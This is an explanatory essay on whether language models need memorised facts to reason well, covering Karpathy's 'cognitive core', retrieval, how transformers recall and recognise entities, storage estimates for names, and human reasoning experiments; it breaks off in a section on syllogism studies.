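# Do language models need memorised facts in order to reason well?

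## What would it mean for reasoning to need memorised facts, and who thinks it does?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. It can do factual recall, which means producing a particular fact about the world, such as the capital of Mongolia, from what training left in the model. It can also reason, which here means combining premises to reach a conclusion that it did not have stored, such as the answer to an arithmetic puzzle that nobody has written down before.

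A language model learns both to recall facts and to reason from the same training text, and it uses the same stored numbers for both. Some researchers think engineers could still remove most of the facts and keep the reasoning, which would leave a much smaller and cheaper model that looks facts up. Others think much of the reasoning would be lost too.

### How a model comes to hold facts

The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes them as knobs that set how strongly the model's units connect to one another. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and they contain no table of facts that an engineer could open and delete. Researchers have found single units that respond to one concept, such as French text, but most units seem to take part in many concepts at once. According to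 the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page, this is part of why it is so hard to tell what a model knows by inspecting it.

Pretraining is the long first stage in which the weights get their values. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them from the internet. Suppose one passage reads: "The Golden Gate Bridge is 2.7 kilometres long, so at a normal walking pace you need a little over half an hour to cross it." To predict "2.7", the model needs a fact. To predict "half an hour", it must either divide a distance by a speed or have seen the sentence before. Both predictions lead to the same kind of adjustment in the same weights. In this passage, remembering the answer works as well as calculating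 it, but across many passages division is more widely useful because it also works for bridges that are new to the model.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who joined Anthropic in May 2026 (La Nación, *Del Rubik al cerebro ampliado con la IA*), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that pretraining does two "unrelated" things at once (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said the model picks up knowledge and also becomes intelligent, because the patterns in the text start up small circuits and algorithms inside the network. His critics would dispute that the two are unrelated.

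A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without help from the prompt. Karpathy calls this a hazy recollection of the training documents and compares text in the prompt to working memory. Patel quantified the contrast using the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves roughly 0.07 bits of weight for each token. When the model runs, each token in the prompt takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, some 35 million times as much. The ratio probably overstates how much gets lost, because most tokens carry little information or nothing new, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. But he and Karpathy agree that a model answers questions about a book more precisely when the text is in the prompt.

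In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents, or the web, and puts the relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers. The model is then working open-book, whereas a model that has only its weights is working closed-book.

A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It uses each step to produce the next, so it can work through a long calculation in small pieces and bring in a fact from a search partway through. Sometimes a model instead combines facts without writing anything, within the single pass of computation that produces one token. This is called latent reasoning, and an ordinary search tool cannot supply a missing fact while it is happening.

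Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In the version Quanta Magazine describes, the large model writes clean training text for the small one. The software blogger Sean Goedecke describes another version in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* In ordinary training, if a sentence ends in "five", the model takes the same penalty for guessing "5" as for guessing "sausage". A distilled model trains on the large model's whole list of probabilities, which ranks "5" well above "sausage", so it learns more from each token. In principle, someone could choose training data that passes on the large model's reasoning without its trivia.

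### Four kinds of knowledge in one problem

Working out how many crossings of a village footbridge equal one crossing of the Golden Gate Bridge requires knowing the length of both. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a Latent Space interview from February 2026, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief AI scientist, used a similar pair of bridges to separate facts worth storing from facts worth looking up.

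Answering requires knowing what the words mean, including that a bridge has two ends, that crossing it means going from one to the other, and that "ground" here refers to distance. The model also needs the length of the Golden Gate Bridge, a common fact that appears in many documents, and the length of the footbridge, which may appear only on one parish website. Facts this rare in training text, such as the name of a small company's chief executive, are called long-tail facts. Finally, the model needs procedural knowledge, which is knowledge of how to do something. Here that means putting both lengths in the same unit and dividing. If the footbridge is 30 metres long, the answer is 90.

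A model could lack any one of these. Without the footbridge's length, it can search and read "30 metres", and it seems odd to call it a worse reasoner for that. Without the length of the Golden Gate, it can search too, but it may also have lost its sense of how long bridges are. If a misplaced decimal point in the search result gave 27 kilometres, it would have less basis for rejecting the figure. Without the procedure, it can't use the two lengths even if both are correct. A page explaining division might help, but only if the model can already follow written instructions, which is also a procedure. Without the word meanings, it can't understand the question or any search results.

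So nobody proposes a model with no knowledge at all. A model has to know what words mean and how to carry out procedures, and it plainly doesn't need to remember a fact about a single footbridge. People disagree about whether it needs common facts, and whether long-tail facts in bulk help it reason in a way that no single one does. The disagreement is harder to settle because the boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are unclear. For example, "Most bridges are shorter than a few kilometres" could count as a fact about the world or as part of understanding the word "bridge".

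### Three senses of "needed"

A model might need facts during training. Perhaps it can only learn to divide distances by speeds from passages about actual bridges and trains, much as a child learns subtraction with apples. Once it has learned the method, it could lose the facts about those bridges and trains and still use it.

A stronger claim is that the finished model needs facts in its weights when it answers questions. If so, a model with all the right methods but few facts would reason worse even with an excellent search tool. It might fail to notice that some fact is relevant and so never search for it, or it might accept an absurd intermediate result.

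Or reasoning might require only that the model has access to the facts, whether in its weights, in the prompt or in a database it can query. This is almost trivially true, since nobody can compare the lengths of two bridges without getting those lengths from somewhere.

In this debate, a pure reasoner is a hypothetical model that reasons well but holds few or no facts about the world. Such a model is impossible only if reasoning needs memorised facts at run time. If a model needs them only during training, a pure reasoner is harder to build but still possible. Someone would have to train a model on facts and then remove them, or train a large model with facts and distil a small one without them.

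Karpathy made a claim of this kind in July 2024, in a post that the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Karpathy compared pretraining to preparing for a closed-book test on reciting arbitrary passages of the internet. He wrote that doing better is hard because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the text, so models have to get larger before they can get smaller. A large model that has memorised the facts helps to rewrite the training data into a better form, the next model trains on the result and helps to rewrite it again, and this repeats until there is a "perfect training set". Karpathy thought that even GPT-2, OpenAI's small model from 2019, would be strong by 2024 standards if it trained on such a set, though it might not remember all of its chemistry. On this view, the final model may never need the memorised facts, even in its own training, but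 the earlier models that helped to produce its training data did.

### Who holds which position

The usual first argument for separating reasoning from memorised facts is that it would save computation. A standard model uses every weight to compute every token, including weights that are irrelevant to the question. Goedecke wonders why a model should multiply through the weights that store the order of the kings of England when someone asks which email in their inbox matters most. Chains of thought make this worse, because a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The argument is weaker for models that use only some of their weights for each token. Advocates of a pure reasoner suppose that most of a model's weights go to storing facts, and that memorising may also hurt its ability to generalise. Some also argue that a model that has to look up its facts would be safer, because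 its requests leave a readable record of what it is reasoning about. They think this record would be hard to fake, because the model needs the facts to do the task.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the most extreme version of the view that a model needs access to facts but need not memorise them. He told a conference in June 2025 that his "platonic ideal" is a very tiny model with superhuman reasoning, a trillion tokens of context (text it can consult while it works) and every tool imaginable, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025). It would not matter whether the model itself contained the knowledge. He said that using models as databases is "sort of ridiculous" because they make slow, expensive and broken ones. Altman presented his ideal as a direction, said that OpenAI was not about to ship it,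 and gave no argument that such a model can exist. Dean told Latent Space that a million tokens already strains existing methods, whose computation grows with the square of the context's length, and that a trillion would take new algorithms.

Karpathy's "cognitive core" is a milder proposal. His 2025 post on it, which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes, described a model of a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as it can in exchange for capability. In October he told Patel that one billion might be enough. He thinks that memory does harm as well as costing money. He argued that models rely on what they remember and so do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. People memorise poorly and have to find general patterns instead, he said, whereas a model can recite a random string after one or two exposures. He also argued that models have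 to be big because most of the internet data they compress is junk, and that most of this compression is "memory work instead of cognitive work". His figure of one billion is a guess about a model he imagined talking to in twenty years' time, based on his sense that doing something interesting surely takes at least a billion parameters.

Goedecke likes the idea but doubts that it will work. People learn a technique from concrete examples and generalise it only after much practice. He suspects that the examples may be "load-bearing", so that a model without them at run time would lose the technique too. He has a separate worry that good reasoning may need many parameters for reasons that have little to do with trivia. He cites interpretability research at Anthropic in which a small model had a pattern of activity for "dog" where a larger one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". If broad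 abstractions require many parameters, a tiny model might reason badly however few facts it stored. Goedecke presents both points as possibilities, but he expects that it will be hard to separate "pure" reasoning from the concrete facts it operates on.

Mowshowitz is more confident, predicting that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong and that a billion parameters is not enough. He also rejects the idea that knowledge gets in the way, and blames poor technique if it does. He writes that a version of himself with equal raw intelligence but far less knowledge would "effectively be kind of dumb", and he cites young people as evidence. It is unclear how far this analogy with humans applies to a machine that can search a library in a second. He calls "knowledge and access to diverse context" integral to thinking, though a search tool could provide at least some of that access. For many tasks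 he would accept a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base", simply to save on computing.

Some people take a position between these camps and would separate some reasoning from some knowledge. In *VibeThinker-3B*, the report on a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning and knowledge storage are "only partially coupled". Their claim is about verifiable reasoning, meaning tasks whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code. These tasks reuse a few skills, such as searching through possible solutions, respecting constraints and correcting errors, so a compact model can hold them. Open-domain knowledge requires covering many separate facts. A model can't work out the length of a footbridge from a general rule, so it has to store each such fact individually. Xu and colleagues say that "general-purpose competence"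 also depends on coverage. This concedes a good deal to those who doubt that reasoning can be separated from knowledge, since such competence includes much of what people want from a reasoner outside mathematics and code.

Karpathy, in effect, holds this view too. When Patel pressed him to go below a billion parameters, he answered that the model should lose only esoteric knowledge and keep "some basic curriculum", because a model that looks everything up cannot reason internally. He disagrees with Altman, who thinks it doesn't matter what the model contains.

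Dean makes nearly the same distinction. He told Latent Space that remembering obscure facts that a search could supply is a poor use of "precious parameter space", but that a model should not be detached from the world either. Knowing the length of the Golden Gate Bridge, he said, gives it a general sense of how long bridges are. For a specialised field such as health care, he would supply some of the knowledge through retrieval and some through further training.

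Everyone who would leave facts out of the weights also relies on the model to look them up when it needs them. When Karpathy's core is asked a factual question beyond its curriculum, it "knows that it doesn't know" and searches for the answer. To do that, it has to recognise, perhaps from a name alone, whether it holds any facts about the thing named.

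## Can a model recognise a name without knowing facts about it?

Entity recognition is a model's internal signal that a name is familiar, whether or not the model can state any facts about the thing it names. Suppose someone asks a language model whether their father, who takes warfarin, can have ibuprofen for a sore knee. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. A model with few stored facts could look both drugs up, but it first has to recognise that "warfarin" is the name of a specific thing.

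The weights that let a model recognise the name "warfarin" might be the same weights that store facts about warfarin. If so, nobody could remove the facts without also removing the model's ability to recognise the name. Whether they are the same weights depends on how a model recalls a fact.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part uses small units called heads to copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into those of later ones. The feed-forward part works on each vector separately and adds whatever its weights associate with the pattern it finds there. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next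 token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Early feed-forward layers add many associations with Beats Music to the vector of the name's last token. Attention then carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the owner from the associations in the name's vector.

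These models can't attend to words that come later in the text. When the model processes "Beats Music" in this sentence, it has no access to "is owned by", so it gathers associations with the name before it can determine which one the sentence will need. A good part of recall can therefore start from the name alone.

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), using about 1,200 sentences for each that the model already completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the sentence, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. They concluded from this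 order that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the name.

They also converted the name's vector into a ranking of words to see what information it contained. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top fifty words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers in a row reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The vector also contained the right answer, but at an average rank of about 1,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. For 68% of the sentences, the right answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer.

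Later work has complicated the view that feed-forward layers store facts and attention retrieves them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models without feed-forward layers and found that, with enough repetition, they stored nearly as much knowledge per weight as ordinary models. Even in GPT-2, which has feed-forward layers, Geva and colleagues found that some attention heads held hundreds of links between subjects and answers in their own weights. They also cite Peter Hase and colleagues' finding that editing weights in one place can change a fact that tracing methods locate in another. The order of events has held up better. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar sequence in Google's Gemma 2 models, where early attention heads merge the parts of a name into its last token and later heads extract the attribute.

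### The recognition argument

*A Technique of Pure Reason*, an online essay published a few weeks before Karpathy's post on the cognitive core, proposes a pure reasoner that gets its facts from tools. The essay describes the main obstacle as not knowing how to train capable models without also training them to memorise. It calls supplying the facts a model needs a "lesser blocker", because retrieval and tools are already standard. If the recognition argument is right, solving this lesser problem would require solving the main one too.

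Goedecke's doubts about a pure reasoner are similar to this argument, but they concern examples and abstractions rather than names. The version below is a reconstruction, not any particular critic's wording.

1. To reason well about a problem, a model must notice which names bear on it.
2. To notice a name, a model needs weights that are specific to that name.
3. Those weights are of the same kind as the weights that hold facts, and the model learns them from the same text.
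4. So a model that recognises names already has most of what it takes to know about their bearers.

If this argument is right, a pure reasoner may still be possible, but it would save little storage, because it would have to keep the names, which take up most of the space.

A reasoner needs some way of noticing names, but for some problems its weights don't have to provide it. A separate program could compare every word of the prompt with a list of ten million names and fetch a paragraph on each match. This works well for the question about the sore knee, because the program fetches a paragraph on each drug, one of them mentions bleeding, and the model only has to read. It works less well for a long contract with several hundred names, most of which make no difference to the question, because something has to judge which names are relevant before the program fetches the facts. A list also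 can't help with a name that matters but isn't in the prompt, which is a problem for search in general.

A model can recognise some names from general patterns, without weights specific to each name. Many drugs that lower cholesterol have names ending in "-statin", so a model that has stored this ending can classify rosuvastatin as one of them without having stored that name. It will also classify the invented name "zorbivastatin" this way. That may be good enough for deciding what to look up, since a search for an invented name will find nothing. But a pattern can't distinguish real names from invented ones that also fit it.

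Guo and Li (2026) tested a similar question in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They treat memorising facts as membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a stored list. In one experiment, they further trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, to tell 10,000 listed items from unlisted ones. The items were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. The unlisted ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes. Any regularities of ISBNs that the model had already learned in pretraining gave it no measurable advantage. With both kinds of item, it used 14 to 22% more information per item than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. A model seems to have to store items one by one when the alternatives are equally plausible.

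A transformer can recognise items without holding any facts about them, if it is trained on bare lists with yes-or-no labels. In the same work, Guo and Li trained tiny two-layer transformers to distinguish 15,145 strings of fifteen random letters from all other such strings. The models learned to give the listed strings high scores, though they also gave high scores to some unlisted ones. The only fact to learn about each string was that it was on the list. Language models instead learn names from sentences that contain information about the bearers, so they may not separate recognising a name from knowing facts about its bearer.

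### What a familiar name sets off inside a model

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a familiarity signal in language models trained on ordinary text. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about each. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

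They then examined the vector at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. They compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names. To find the most general signal, they scored each direction by its performance on its worst entity type and kept the highest scorers.

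One of the resulting directions in the smaller model responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. Another responds to the invented player Wilson Brown, to "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men". Such directions separate known names from unknown ones best in the middle and later layers. Spelling could explain the response to "Joordan", but is unlikely to explain the response to "Wilson Brown". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name directions were active more often on these, as expected for songs the models had not seen.

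To see whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined some of the questions. It declined almost all of them when they added the unknown-name direction, and far fewer when they removed that direction from the weights. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern more weakly.

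These directions affect recall as well as refusal. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name direction to a known name made the heads attend to that name less. So in these models, the familiarity signal helps control how much of the information stored about a name reaches the later layers.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation with a user (a feature is much the same as a direction in the work on Gemma). A second group, also active by default, responds to unfamiliar names and reinforces the first. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the features Haiku has learned for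 Jordan activate more general features for known entities, and these suppress the "can't answer" group.

When the researchers activated the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the known-answer features during the question about Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical". The account is incomplete, though, because activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. Ferrando and colleagues also needed large interventions, with additions about twice the size of the vector they were changing.

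Both sets of results support the claim that recognising a name and recalling facts about it use some of the same mechanisms. Haiku's familiarity signal depends on features specific to Jordan, and Gemma's helps to control the attention heads that retrieve the answer. But neither result shows that a model must know facts about a name to recognise it. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known only if the model could state two facts about it, so their known-name signal was bound to correlate with knowledge. Names that a model recognises but knows little about would most likely be among the entities they discarded, such as those about which it gets just one fact right.

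One of Haiku's mistakes comes closer to separating recognition of a name from knowledge of facts about it. The Anthropic researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, and it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku eventually declined to answer. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model apparently couldn't name one of his papers. But it had some information about him, because the paper it gave is about deep learning, which is his field. Models seem to learn to recognise a name along with a rough idea of who or what it refers to.

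Showing that a model lacks a fact is hard, because a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original text that leads up to it, or a question placed after that text. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they didn't write out intermediate steps. Writing out the steps recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that models couldn't recall directly. Ferrando and colleagues may therefore have classed some entities as unknown when the model had stored facts about them but couldn't recall them.

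The direction of a question also mattered. Models did worse when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club than when asked where Oasis played theirs, but in multiple choice they picked the right answer equally well in both directions. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* calls this kind of multiple-choice success recognition. That is a different ability from finding a name familiar, but it is still relevant to the recognition argument. To know a fact fully, a model must both store it in its weights and be able to retrieve it from the question asked. The mechanisms for recognition may not provide much of what retrieval requires.

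### What it would cost to recognise ten million names

Shared machinery doesn't show how much capacity a model would save by dropping the facts. That depends on how much information a weight can hold and how much a name requires.

Capacity is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. Allen-Zhu and Li measured it by inventing biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They generated these details at random, so a model could get them right only by storing them. After training models of many sizes on the biographies, they calculated the least information each model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. The models levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and at 1 bit per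 parameter when it appeared 100 times.

By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and cites a measurement of about 3.6 by Morris and colleagues.

Suppose a model has to recognise 10 million names and may wrongly treat 1% of unfamiliar names as familiar. It needs at least log₂(100), or 6.64, bits per name. To see why, imagine a long numbered catalogue of random rules, each of which classifies 1% of all possible names as familiar. A given rule has a 1 in 100 chance of classifying any particular name on the list as familiar, so its chance of doing so for all 10 million is 1 in 100^10,000,000. Finding a rule that works would mean searching about that many rules,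 and writing down its number takes 10 million times log₂(100) bits. This is a classical result about data structures called filters, and Guo and Li derive it as a special case of their own theorem.

Ten million names at 6.64 bits each take about 66 million bits, or 33 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Adding a type for each name, such as "drug" or "village", takes another log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits per name if there are 1,000 equally likely types. The table extends the calculation to further attributes of 10 bits each, enough to pick one of about a thousand options.

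| What the model stores for each name | Bits per name | Parameters for 10 million names | Share of the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is familiar | 6.6 | 33 million | 3% |
| Familiarity and type | 16.6 | 83 million | 8% |
| Familiarity, type and 5 attributes | 66.6 | 333 million | 31% |
| Familiarity, type and 20 attributes | 216.6 | 1.1 billion | 100% |

On these figures, the conclusion of the recognition argument is wrong about storage, because two abilities can use the same machinery and still need very different amounts of space. Recognising all 10 million names takes 3% of the storage needed to recall twenty facts about each bearer. The names would fill a thirtieth of a one-billion-parameter core of the kind Karpathy imagines, whereas the full records would not fit.

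In Allen-Zhu and Li's made-up biographies, recognising a name also takes less information than storing the facts about the person, though the difference is smaller. They drew the names from 160 million possible ones. For a set of 100,000 people, their formula gives roughly 11 bits to specify each name and about 47 more for the attributes. The name accounts for about a fifth of the total, and here those bits are enough to store an exact list of the names, with no false alarms.

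Someone who believes the recognition argument could reply that a model can be familiar with a name without noticing that it matters. To see that warfarin bears on a question about ibuprofen, the model needs to have stored that warfarin affects clotting. Knowing that warfarin is a drug isn't enough, because most drugs have no bearing on the answer. This is a good reply, and it means the model may have to store more about each name. If judging relevance takes five attributes per name, the model already stores about a third of the full record. Nobody has measured how many it takes, and the number must vary between subjects. Knowing a name's type might be enough for villages but not for drugs. Where the type is enough to prompt a search, the model can get the remaining details from the page that the search returns.

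The figures in the table are idealised lower bounds. They assume that names are random strings, that the model stores them with no waste, and that attributes are independent of one another. But a drug's type helps predict many of its other properties, so the full record takes less storage than the table suggests, and the gap is somewhat narrower. Guo and Li's theorem concerns facts that nobody could infer, so applying it to names extends it, although the mathematics holds for any list whose items follow no usable pattern.

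Training on real text also wastes much of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text in a ratio of one to seven. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. If the same loss applied to names, familiarity alone would take about 1.3 billion parameters instead of 33 million, and the full records would take over 40 billion. The ratio between the two would stay the same, but even the names would no longer fit in Karpathy's core. The loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker before the useful text, much as a web address might show that a passage comes from Wikipedia. This gives some support to Karpathy's complaint that models are large partly because their training data are bad.

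Adding names to a finished model also seems to take many parameters. In an experiment with ISBNs and random numbers, Guo and Li froze the pretrained weights and trained a small set of additional ones. The additional weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, about a tenth of what their models stored when trained from scratch.

A model needs to recognise far fewer than the 10 million names assumed above if the only purpose is to know when to search. Karpathy's core would only have to recognise the names in its basic curriculum and could search for any other name, much as Haiku treats every name as unfamiliar until something suppresses that default. If the curriculum covered 100,000 people, places and things, recognising their names with 1% false alarms would take about 330,000 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The model would need the longer list only if it had to judge from memory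 which unfamiliar names deserve a search.

Some false alarms will remain however short the list is. Guo and Li show that when memory is limited and training uses the standard penalty for errors, the best strategy is to give every listed item, and some unlisted ones, the same high confidence. No cut-off on confidence can then remove the false alarms without also rejecting the listed items. Each extra bit of memory per item halves the false alarm rate, but if the possible items vastly outnumber the listed ones, bringing the rate to zero would take unlimited memory. On this account, a model may invent facts about Wilson Brown because it has too little memory, even if it uses that memory well.

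If a model has a search tool, failing to recognise a name it has facts about only leads to an unnecessary search. Wrongly recognising a name is worse, because the model may invent an answer. By Guo and Li's formula, letting the model miss one listed name in ten could cut these false alarms from 1% to about 0.4% with the same 6.64 bits per name.

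## Do models reason better about familiar things?

A model that recognises "warfarin" as the name of a drug can look the drug up, but it then has to reason about what it reads. Karpathy's cognitive core would do this with a general reasoning skill. One objection is that there may not be much general skill to have, because people nearly always reason about something in particular, and doing it well depends mostly on knowing the subject. A pharmacist checking a prescription, for example, knows which interactions are common, what to ask the patient and which worries to dismiss. Without her knowledge of drugs, she would have little of this skill left. On this view, a model with a general method and a search tool would be like a clever person who has medical textbooks but no medical training.

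The argument is older than language models. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, based it on two decades of work on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Their Knowledge Principle is that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its knowledge of the task's domain. They thought only a small part of this knowledge could be used in other domains without losing most of its power. They also proposed that intelligence requires no undiscovered method of reasoning, because reasoning strategies are themselves knowledge.

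Their main example was Dendral, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one chemical formula, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom forms cut this to about 14.7 million, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum cut it to about 1.3 million. The first principles of chemistry then removed only another sixth. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, another kind of measurement, left a single structure. That last step somewhat overstates the effect of the rules, since it also added new measurements, but the program couldn't have used those measurements without rules for interpreting them.

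This supports the need for knowledge, but Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition of knowledge includes methods, models and rules of thumb. Much of it is procedural, which advocates of a pure reasoner want to keep anyway. Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to match a competent practitioner at many useful tasks. The rules for each subject would take far less storage than the millions of long-tail facts that a large model holds.

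General knowledge of the world takes more storage. To understand "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader has to know that statues don't fly and that people do, in aeroplanes. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that a writer can assume "perhaps a few million" shared items of this kind. At a generous 100 bits each, 3 million items would fill 150 million parameters, given the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured under good conditions. A one-billion-parameter core would have room for them. So one can accept much of the argument from particular content and still think a model could do without most of its facts.

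### Two experiments on people

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it, but most people miss the 7.

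Now suppose each card stands for a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, Coke, 22 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards to turn over are beer and 16, for the same logical reason. Richard Griggs and James Cox gave both versions to students in Florida in 1982. Nearly three-quarters solved the drinking version, and none solved the abstract one.

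The improvement seems to come from general knowledge of how permission works, including the habit of checking people who might be breaking a rule, rather than from facts about beer. Griggs and Cox found no such improvement with a rule about which transport someone takes to which city, even though the students knew about cars and cities. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak later found that many people can solve a version that names no particular activity and refers only to an action that requires a precondition.

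Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tested the effect of subject knowledge more directly. They divided 64 pupils aged about 12 to 14 into four groups of 16 by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning, in five parts. After each part, the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it.

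The account contained 197 separate ideas. Among pupils who knew baseball, good readers recalled 131.5 of them on average and poor readers 113.8. Among pupils who knew little about the game, good readers recalled 68.4 and poor readers 48.4. On average, pupils who knew baseball recalled about 64 more ideas than those who knew little about it, and good readers recalled about 19 more than poor readers. Recht and Leslie found no statistically significant effect of reading ability, but with 16 pupils in a group they could easily have missed a modest one, and good readers recalled more at both levels of baseball knowledge.

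The pupils could learn what happened in this half inning only from the text, yet those who knew the game took in far more of it. This is some evidence against the idea that a model with few stored facts can manage by reading. However, the experiment measured recall and summarising rather than inference. A child also has to remember the story, whereas a model can reread its whole prompt at each step. And the knowledge that set these pupils apart was mostly an understanding of how baseball works, which would belong in a basic curriculum.

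### When content helps and when it misleads

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are actually true, so an experimenter can change the subject matter and leave the logic alone, which makes syllogisms a convenient test. The table shows one valid and one invalid form, each in three versions. The versions in real words are examples reproduced in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025).

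| Form | Familiar, believable conclusion | Nonsense words | Conclusion that violates belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All blargs have zimons. Glorps are blargs. So glorps have zimons. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All blargs need zimons. Glorps need zimons. So glorps are blargs. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

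Someone who ignored the logic and asked only whether the conclusion was true would judge the robins and the mice correctly, but would wrongly accept the argument about roses and wrongly reject the one about whales. Real-world knowledge neither helps nor misleads with the nonsense versions. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on judgements of logic a content effect, and people show it reliably.

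Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that the language models of the time showed content effects too, both on syllogisms and on Wason's cards. Results have since changed a good deal with models that write out their reasoning. For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types of premise pair, with a balance of believable and unbelievable conclusions. They measured how much accuracy a model loses when the believability of the conclusion suggests the wrong answer, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. A score of 0 means that believability has no effect on the model's answers, and 1 means that it determines them completely.

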